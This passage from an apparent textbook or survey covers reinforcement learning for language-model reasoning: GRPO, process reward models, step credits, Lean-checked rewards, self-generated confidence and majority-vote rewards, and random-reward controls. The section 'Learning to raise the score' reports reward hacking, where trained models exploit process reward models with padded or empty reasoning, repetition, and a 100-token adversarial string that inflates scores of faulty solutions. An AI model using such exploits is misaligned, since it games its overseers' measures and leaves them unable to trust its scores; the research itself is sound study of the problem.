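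Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every line of a wrong solution gets −0.58, even if the only mistake is an arithmetic slip in the last line, and a pointless detour in a correct solution gets 1.73. These errors average out over many solutions, because good steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, but they make learning noisy.

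As noted earlier, a group of all-correct or all-wrong solutions teaches the model nothing, since every advantage is zero. With a success rate of p and a group of G solutions, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Groups in which every solution fails are common on hard problems. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward at all before training on 46% of the problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO through the training data lowered these figures only to 40% and 78%. The model may even get worse on such problems, because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty still applies when the reward provides no learning signal.

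### Where step rewards come from

The most direct source of step-by-step rewards is human judgement. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions and used them to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which estimates the probability that the latest step in a partial solution is correct. They used the PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. For training, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using the logarithm of this probability as the step's reward.

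Human labels are expensive, so most later methods derive step rewards from final answers. In Math-Shepherd (2024), a model finishes each partial solution several times, and the share of these *continuations* that reach the correct answer becomes the label for the latest step. VinePPO (2025) uses continuations directly during training. It generates nine from every step and credits the step with how much it changes the estimated chance of success. A learned critic can predict this chance without continuations, but less accurately.

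A model that almost never solves a problem will also fail from nearly every partial solution, so its own continuations can't be used to tell good steps from bad ones. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) therefore measure progress with a second model, the *prover*, whose chance of success may rise more clearly after a good step.

PRIME (2025) gets step rewards from a language model trained only on outcomes. The reward for a token is proportional to

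log [probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model]

A token gets a positive reward if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Training on outcomes fits the sum of these rewards to predict whether the solution is correct, so no one has to label individual steps.

The chance of success after a step is an unreliable measure of whether that step is correct. It hardly changes when a model makes a slip that it nearly always notices and fixes, and it remains low after a valid step that follows an uncorrected error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, therefore train a PRM on the assumption that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. The resulting PRM locates errors better than PRMs that learn from continuations, although the assumption fails when faulty reasoning happens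 to give the right answer.

### Crediting changes in the chance of success

Suppose a model writes a three-step solution that ends in a wrong answer, with these estimates along the way:

| Point in the solution | Estimated chance of success | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.5 | |
| After step 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| After step 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| After step 3 (wrong answer) | 0 | −0.2 |

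The credits add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting estimate (0.5). Step 1 now gets positive credit, and step 2 gets most of the negative credit.

These credits are the outcome reward plus a potential-based shaping reward with γ = 1. The potential is the chance of success, and it drops to zero when the solution ends. When the credits are added up, the potentials in between cancel, so the total for any solution to this problem is its outcome minus 0.5. The best policy therefore stays the same.

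That argument is about totals, but these methods usually give each token only the credit for its own step, so that a good step doesn't share the blame for a later mistake. This is correct if the estimates are exact, because the credit then equals the step's advantage. Suppose instead that the estimate after step 1 is 0.9. The credits become +0.4, −0.7 and −0.2. They still add up to −0.5, but step 1 gets twice the credit it deserves, and the extra blame goes to step 2, so it doesn't offset the excess credit on step 1's tokens.

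With four continuations and a true chance of 0.7, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23, which is larger than the credit of 0.2. This noise averages out over many solutions. A learned scorer is more dangerous because it has errors that recur, and the model can learn to exploit them.

GRPO's normalised outcome reward can also outweigh the credit for a good step. If half the group's solutions are correct, the failed solution in the example has an advantage of −1. Adding the step credits gives −0.8, −1.5 and −1.2, so training on this solution makes even the good first step less likely.

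The combination also changes how much each problem counts. In a large group, GRPO in effect weights a problem with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 3.33 at 10%. Exact step credits add 1 to both weights, which raises the first by 50% and the second by 30%. This change matters because a real model uses the same parameters for all problems and can't optimize each one separately.

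### What continuations cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether the benefit of continuations justifies the computation they use. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and committed to their main comparisons in writing beforehand. They tested step rewards on four of the models, using MATH problems with numerical answers.

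For the main step reward, Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five fixed points and sampled four continuations from each point. A continuation is on average about half as long as a full solution, so the twenty continuations use roughly as many tokens as ten solutions. They should therefore make up about ten elevenths of all generated tokens, which matches the measured share of 91%. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 50 updates using step rewards and 584 using outcome rewards alone.

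On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the step rewards were 1.5 percentage points ahead after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. Counting tokens somewhat overstates the time continuations take, because a computer can generate many of them at once and the model isn't trained on them. But at equal training time the step rewards were still 7.8 points behind, and they trailed in all twelve repetitions. On the three Qwen3 models, with three runs each, they were between 8 and 10 points behind at equal tokens.

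Versions that used less compute trailed outcome-only GRPO by less. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 12 new runs for each continuation method and 24 for each critic.

| Source of credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
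| Critic, outcome minus predicted success | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations added little noise to the updates. Even with four continuations per cut, their randomness accounted for only about 4% of the updates' average squared size. The critics generated no extra tokens, but fitting them increased training time by almost a quarter, which cancelled the one small gain.

The equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method runs out of tokens, so a step reward might have caught up later. In another experiment with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained four step-reward versions for at least as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its whole budget. None overtook it. Two trailed by 1.1 points, though the difference could be chance for the version with one continuation per cut. The version with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points, and one that also trained on its continuations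 trailed by 5.2.

Singh and colleagues had better results from choosing which problems to train on. They predicted the model's chance of success on 24 problems at a time and trained mostly on those where it was closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8. But outcome-only GRPO came within half a point of these results after a simple change to its learning rate, so a poorly tuned baseline could have made either kind of method look better than it was.

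### A well-aimed update that ruined the model

Before a full training run, researchers can check whether a step reward pushes the model in the right direction. Singh and colleagues computed the cosine between the part of the update that only a step reward can produce and a separate estimate of the direction that increases success. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical.

A separate set of runs used a higher learning rate and added the step credits to GRPO's advantage with different weights. With weights of 1 or less, final accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. Accuracy at that weight fell from 25% to 12% during training, but the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1.

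By this measure, the step reward therefore still pointed the right way while the model got worse. The model had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs, measured by KL divergence, and its choice of tokens had become much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward. The cosine measures only direction, and a direction that helps over a short distance can do harm over a long one. The reference direction also came from continuations, so agreeing with it did not guarantee higher accuracy in the final test.

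### Larger models and longer tasks

Singh and colleagues' results are strong evidence about small models on short mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about anything else. The main experiment limited solutions to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the model's first attempts, so part of what the model learned was to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. The only test on larger models was a sweep of 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, in which no step reward beat the average gain from rewarding outcomes alone.

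The experiments also used simplified versions of published methods. The published version of VinePPO starts its continuations at the ends of reasoning steps instead of at fixed positions, and it trains models already fine-tuned on the task. Its developers report that it matched the best accuracy of PPO, the actor-critic method, in as little as a third of the time and did better than GRPO.

Longer tasks need better credit assignment, but they also make continuations use more compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one. In one set of software engineering tasks, an agent took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Running one continuation from every turn would take about 4.2 million tokens, as many as 32 further attempts. But a single outcome is even less informative in such tasks,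 because one bad command near the start can spoil dozens of good ones. It is an open question whether continuations would help enough there to justify the extra compute.

Many agents also can't return exactly to an earlier point. Copying the conversation restores the text, but not the files, web pages or other programs that the agent has changed. Past records don't fully solve this problem. Suppose an unrecorded condition determines which action an agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. The records would look the same whether the action helped or the agent succeeded in spite of it.

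### Steps that a proof checker can verify

Process rewards are much easier to obtain when a program already checks every step, as in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*, and the checker reports where the first error occurs.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into rewards. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method then subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to GRPO's advantage at the first token of each tactic, where the model chooses what kind of step to take.

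If a quarter of the proofs succeed, tactics in successful proofs score 0.75, valid tactics in failed proofs −0.30, and faulty tactics −0.35. Training therefore still penalizes valid tactics in failed proofs, only slightly less than faulty ones. If every proof fails, valid tactics score −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1, so the model still gets a training signal, whereas ordinary GRPO would provide none.

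Kim and Yun tested the method on two models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of formal problems, allowing either 32 or 64 attempts per problem. On MiniF2F, which consists mainly of competition problems, the training raised the share of problems one model solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2%. Outcome rewards alone accounted for 1.2 of these 2.5 points. Across all eight comparisons, the step rewards added between 0 and 1.4 points to the results from outcome rewards alone.

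These gains are small, but they require almost no extra computation because the program has to run Lean anyway to check the finished proof. Lean also rejects faulty steps, even when the reasoning is fluent. However, it only checks whether a tactic is allowed, and an allowed tactic may not bring the proof any closer to its goal. Kim and Yun describe their rewards as an approximation to potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. The fixed scores of −0.05 and −0.1 do not measure that chance, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't strictly apply.

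### Comparing answers before and after a tool call

Some of an agent's steps, such as tool calls, are easy to isolate. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. The model is prompted for a short answer just before the code runs and another after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the tool call's reward is the change in score. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one therefore earns 2, and a call that does the reverse earns −2. Estimating the call's value this way takes two short answers instead of a set of full continuations.

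The comparison also makes it useless for the model to cheat by writing a conclusion into its reasoning early and copying it whenever it is later asked for an answer. That would raise the scores before and after the tool call equally, leaving the difference unchanged.

The program uses the difference to decide which parts of the text receive the final reward. If a tool call turns a right answer into a wrong one, the program penalizes only the code and the later reasoning. If the answer is right with or without the call, it rewards only the earlier reasoning.

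The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier agent of this kind, though the agents differ in more than their rewards. A newer 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% without any tools. When the agent makes several tool calls, it gives its second answer only after the last call, so the difference between the two answers measures the combined effect of all the calls.

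### Learning to raise the score

A PRM can score every step in a single pass, without generating continuations, but the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using only a PRM's scores. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but accuracy stayed below 4%. The problems came from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, so the model might have solved few of them with any reward, but the scores had still stopped being a useful guide to accuracy. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in score to changes in style.

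The model exploited the two process reward models (PRMs) in different ways. It wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning with Skywork, and very little with Qwen, which left few places for an error. In a separate test, when solutions were paired with unrelated questions, Skywork's scores typically dropped by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. A string of 100 specially chosen tokens, many of them words such as "therefore" and "thus", raised the average score of faulty solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 on the smallest Skywork model. The attack was much less effective on the two larger PRMs.

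How a program combines the step scores affects which forms of reward hacking work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identifies adding the scores up as a main cause of hacking. Ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each add up to 5, while five good steps that score 0.9 each add up to only 4.5, so a model can get a higher reward by padding its solution. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.5 and 0.9, which ranks the better solution first. But in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, where the Qwen PRM used the lowest score, the model learned to write almost nothing.

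A model can also raise its process reward by repeating itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques of other models' answers learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent the damage. In a small pilot with three runs per method, Singh and colleagues trained a model on the scores of a fixed PRM. The model stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and accuracy was 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for outcome-only GRPO. With the outcome reward added, accuracy was 4.0%.

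DeepSeek gave three reasons for not relying on PRMs when it trained its reasoning model R1 in 2025. First, the steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned scorer encourages reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process. R1 became one of the best-known examples of what a model can learn from outcome rewards.

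### Limiting what step scores can change

One remedy, used in VeriGate, is to apply a PRM only where the verifier gives no guidance. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, it uses step scores. To calculate each step's credit, it adds the step's score to all later scores in the solution, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation.

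The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, outcomes only | 26.6% |
| PRM score in place of the verifier | 10.0% |
| PRM score only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
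| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups raised accuracy the most, from 10.0% to 26.7%, even with a single combined score per solution. VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points, mostly because of one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall gain of about 20%, but that figure is an average of relative increases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate on the smaller model.

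Subtracting the average cancels the effect of any trick that raises all the summed scores for a problem equally, but some distortions remain. If a solution has ten steps that all score 0.5, the sums fall from 5 at the first step to 0.5 at the last. Their average is 2.75, so the first five steps look good and the last five look bad, although the PRM gave them all the same score.

Another remedy is to let step rewards influence which attempts the model is trained on, but not which attempts it learns to prefer. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that take many turns to finish a task. The step rewards came from a network trained to predict the final result as a sum of per-turn scores. When an agent was trained to shop on a simulated website using only these rewards, its success rate rose and then fell, while the average step reward kept climbing.

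RSPO therefore repeats this cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts tasks, and the program replaces its step rewards with the actual outcomes.
3. The original agent trains on outcomes for three updates. One eighth of its data comes from the copy's most successful attempts, and the rest from its own.

Cho and Tran similarly use intrinsic rewards to explore and task rewards to learn. With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RSPO raised the success rate from 65.1% to 70.6% on the shopping task and from 69.0% to 74.7% on simulated household tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.5 and 1.8 points, respectively. Each result averages only three runs.

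Training the copy roughly doubles the number of updates, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't include the extra ones. But when Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcomes instead of step rewards, with everything else unchanged, the success rate on the shopping task was only 64.1%. The step rewards therefore seem to have led the copy to useful attempts that it would otherwise have missed, even though they were a poor target for the final agent.

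## Language models that reward themselves

Process rewards depend on human labels, known answers or a program that can check the work, and many questions have none of these. In 2025 several groups trained language models on rewards calculated entirely from the models' own output. These are intrinsic rewards, but they are almost the opposite of a novelty bonus, because they favour answers the model already gives often or with confidence.

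### Confidence and agreement as rewards

When a model writes a solution of L tokens, it assigns a probability pₜ(v) at each position t to every token v in its vocabulary of M tokens. One measure of its confidence is *self-certainty*:

−(1/LM) Σₜ Σᵥ log(M pₜ(v))

This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities. Another measure is *token entropy*, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The reward is the negative of the entropy, so confident solutions score higher:

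(1/L) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The *majority-vote* reward depends only on the final answers, not on these probabilities. The model solves the same problem several times, and a solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one in the group and 0 otherwise.

The two confidence measures don't always agree. The table shows both for a single position and a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
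|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | −0.71 |

Self-certainty can be higher when a model splits its probability between two tokens than when it gives one token 97%, because the measure depends mostly on how little probability the model gives the remaining tokens.

### Amplifying the favourite answer

Suppose a model answers a problem with 12 half the time, 10 in 30% of attempts and 15 in 20%. With enough attempts, the vote picks 12. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what happens if training goes all the way to the best policy for this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the favourite answer, its new probability is

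p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the favourite by about 2.72.

| Round | Answer 12 | Answer 10 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 99.3% if the correct answer is 12, but falls from 30% to 0.4% if it is 10. The training is identical either way because the reward never uses the correct answer. Each real update makes a smaller change in the same direction.

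If training on one problem didn't affect the others, this would limit how much the model could improve. With six problems of the first kind and four of the second, accuracy starts at 42% and can't rise above 60%, the share of problems where the model's most common answer was right at the start.

He et al. checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether that was right or wrong. But problems share the model's parameters, so training on one can change the answer to another. When they trained on each of six problems where the most rewarded solution was usually wrong, the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

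### Large gains without an answer key

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the checked-answer reward in GRPO with self-certainty and called the result Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared Intuitor with two other versions of GRPO, one that rewarded matching the correct answer and one that rewarded matching the model's most common answer. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval asks the model to predict the output of a short program.

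| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor as matching GRPO on mathematics, although it scored 3.4 and 2.4 points lower on the two tests. It did better than GRPO on programming, which none of these versions had been trained on.

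A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from a reward that contains no answers. Before training it produced repetitive text, so the training probably helped it use skills it already had.

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model trains on the test questions without their answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 solutions per question, took the most common answer as the label, and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME contest and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Mistral-Nemo gained 10 points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

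On another contest, AMC, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. This is higher than the model could have reached by learning from each problem separately, so learning must have carried over between problems. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model finishing more solutions within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

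Zuo and colleagues explain the AIME result by what they call "lucky hits". At first the most common answer, which serves as the label, was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because a wrong solution usually disagrees with the label even when the label is also wrong, and so correctly receives 0. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. If 10 of 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other 54 are wrong in different ways, 84% of the solutions receive the correct reward, but the only ones reinforced are the 10 that share the wrong answer.

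### When the gains turn into losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed several models for longer. They tested self-certainty, token entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
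| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

Only the model specialised in mathematics kept its gains. The instruction-tuned model, which had been trained further to follow requests, got worse from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low initial entropy. When they blended its parameters with those of the ordinary 3B model, the blends that started with higher entropy improved more.

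For Qwen2.5-3B, even the early gain was mostly a matter of presentation. Before training, the model gave 291 correct answers on MATH-500, but 31 were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 steps it gave 289 correct answers, with only one in the wrong format. After 40 steps, only 261 answers were correct. (The paper's text gives 235 for this last figure, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

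Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer during training. They tend to appear where the model is uncertain and may change its approach, so a reward for confidence discourages them. This can help when a model would otherwise keep rechecking a correct answer until it reached the token limit, but it hurts when rechecking would have caught a mistake. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per solution. Its score on the 2025 AIME, with a limit of 20,480 tokens, fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

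He and colleagues later compared five such rewards on about 17,000 problems, tuning the settings for each. With the majority vote, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first did as well as with correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the vote-based reward kept rising. Nearly all settings they tried eventually failed, and even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

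- Self-certainty and majority vote deteriorated slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made the solutions very short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.
- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Wrong majority answers seem to be the main cause of collapse under majority voting. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training stayed stable when the researchers masked them. Without masking, the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply, so each round of training made the next round's labels worse. Masking required knowing the correct answers, so it can't prevent collapse when they are unavailable.

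### Predicting and delaying the collapse

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the size of the training set. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They suggest that a model can memorise the answers it already gives most often to a few problems without changing much else. In one test, nearly all the majority answers to 32 training problems were wrong, but accuracy on two other contests still improved. This makes test-time training on a small set safer than long training on a large one.

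He and colleagues also use the collapse to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train the model on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They say the test requires no correct answers, but this seems to apply only to the training on majority votes, since checking whether a reward is correct requires the answer.

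Other methods look for warning signs or better labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that very common answers are mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, so moderately common answers cause most of the misleading rewards. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leader changes, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check popular answers, which can overturn a wrong leading answer.

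Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, keep self-certainty but change how solutions compete. Their method, SIF, works as follows:

1. It calculates the self-certainty of every token in a solution and sorts the values from highest to lowest.
2. It averages these values in ten windows spread along the sorted list.
3. One solution beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
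4. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

SIF compares solutions window by window, so a few extremely confident tokens can't decide the outcome as they can in Intuitor. Suppose solution A has an average confidence of 40 in one window and 10 in the other nine, while B averages 12 in all ten. Intuitor would give A the higher reward, because its overall average is 13, but B wins nine of the ten windows under SIF. SIF also leaves out solutions that are too short and groups in which every solution gets the same reward.

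The table shows average accuracy on twelve benchmarks in mathematics and science. The SIF results come from the end of training, while the others come from the point where each method did best on a validation set.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 39.2% | 24.7% |
| Intuitor | 34.5% | 43.5% | 24.9% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 35.6% | 43.7% | 27.1% |
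| SIF | 39.2% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 36.1% | 43.8% | 27.6% |

During Qwen3-1.7B's training with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. SIF avoided such a collapse, although in one comparison its accuracy fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end. Simpler changes worked less well. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most confident solutions in each group, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. All three models are small, so it is unclear whether SIF would still prevent collapse in longer training of larger models.

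### Random rewards that also raise scores

SIF did better than GRPO with correct answers on both Qwen models, which is surprising for a reward that can't tell right from wrong. A control experiment from 2025 gives a reason to be cautious about such gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The paper's original abstract gives these gains on MATH-500:

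| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

The majority vote beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, so most of its gain on this model can be explained without assuming that the model can identify correct answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push above 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts increases more for rare tokens than for common ones. On balance, this strengthens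 the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning by writing code, which happens to help it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark that the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that clipping is too weak to matter, and that strong models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes when most answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy.

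Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems with versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and the latest could also improve greatly with random rewards.

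In their most striking test, they replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best run is unusual, however, and identifying it requires the correct answers. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

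A convincing test of a self-generated reward therefore needs a random-reward run on the same model, preferably repeated, and problems the model can't have memorised. The main comparisons for Intuitor and SIF include no such run. SIF's largest gain was also on Qwen2.5-Math, at 15.2 points, compared with only 1.5 points on Llama. An unusually low starting score makes any training look more effective, so Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models.

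### Rewarding uncertainty when answers can be checked

When a verifier is available, some methods encourage the model to stay uncertain, because making it more confident can reduce the variety of its answers without lowering its score on a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. It solves 10% of them on average with one attempt each, but with 32 attempts it has a 1 − 0.9³² = 96.6% chance of solving each problem at least once. If training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the others, it scores 10% whether it gets one attempt or 32.

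The simplest remedy is to add a bonus to the advantage from the checked answer for tokens chosen where the entropy was high. EntropyAdv gives this bonus in both correct and wrong solutions. Another method, 80/20, learns only from the most uncertain tokens, so when a solution fails, it concentrates the penalties on those tokens, even though they may be where the model could have recovered.

In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) returned to different points in finished solutions and had Qwen3-4B-Base continue 64 times from each. When the original solution was correct, continuations from an uncertain point succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% from a confident one. When the original solution was wrong, continuations from an uncertain point did better, succeeding 16.3% of the time compared with 7.0% from a confident one.

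Their method, EAPO, therefore gives uncertain tokens more of the credit for a success and confident tokens more of the blame for a failure. It rescales each token's entropy to a number h between 0 and 1 and multiplies the solution's advantage A by the weight

exp(κ × sign(A) × h) / average of the same expression over the solution

where κ sets the strength of the effect. With κ = 1 and two tokens, one with h = 1 and one with h = 0, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54 in a correct solution and 0.54 and 1.46 in a wrong one. The weights always average 1, so EAPO moves credit between tokens without adding a separate reward for uncertainty.

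The table averages the published scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "One attempt" is the average accuracy over 32 attempts, and "any of 32" is the share of problems the model solved at least once.

| Method | 4B model, one attempt | 4B model, any of 32 | 8B model, one attempt | 8B model, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.7% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| GRPO | 24.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
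| EntropyAdv | 25.4% | 53.4% | 27.3% | 52.9% |
| 80/20 | 24.5% | 51.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |
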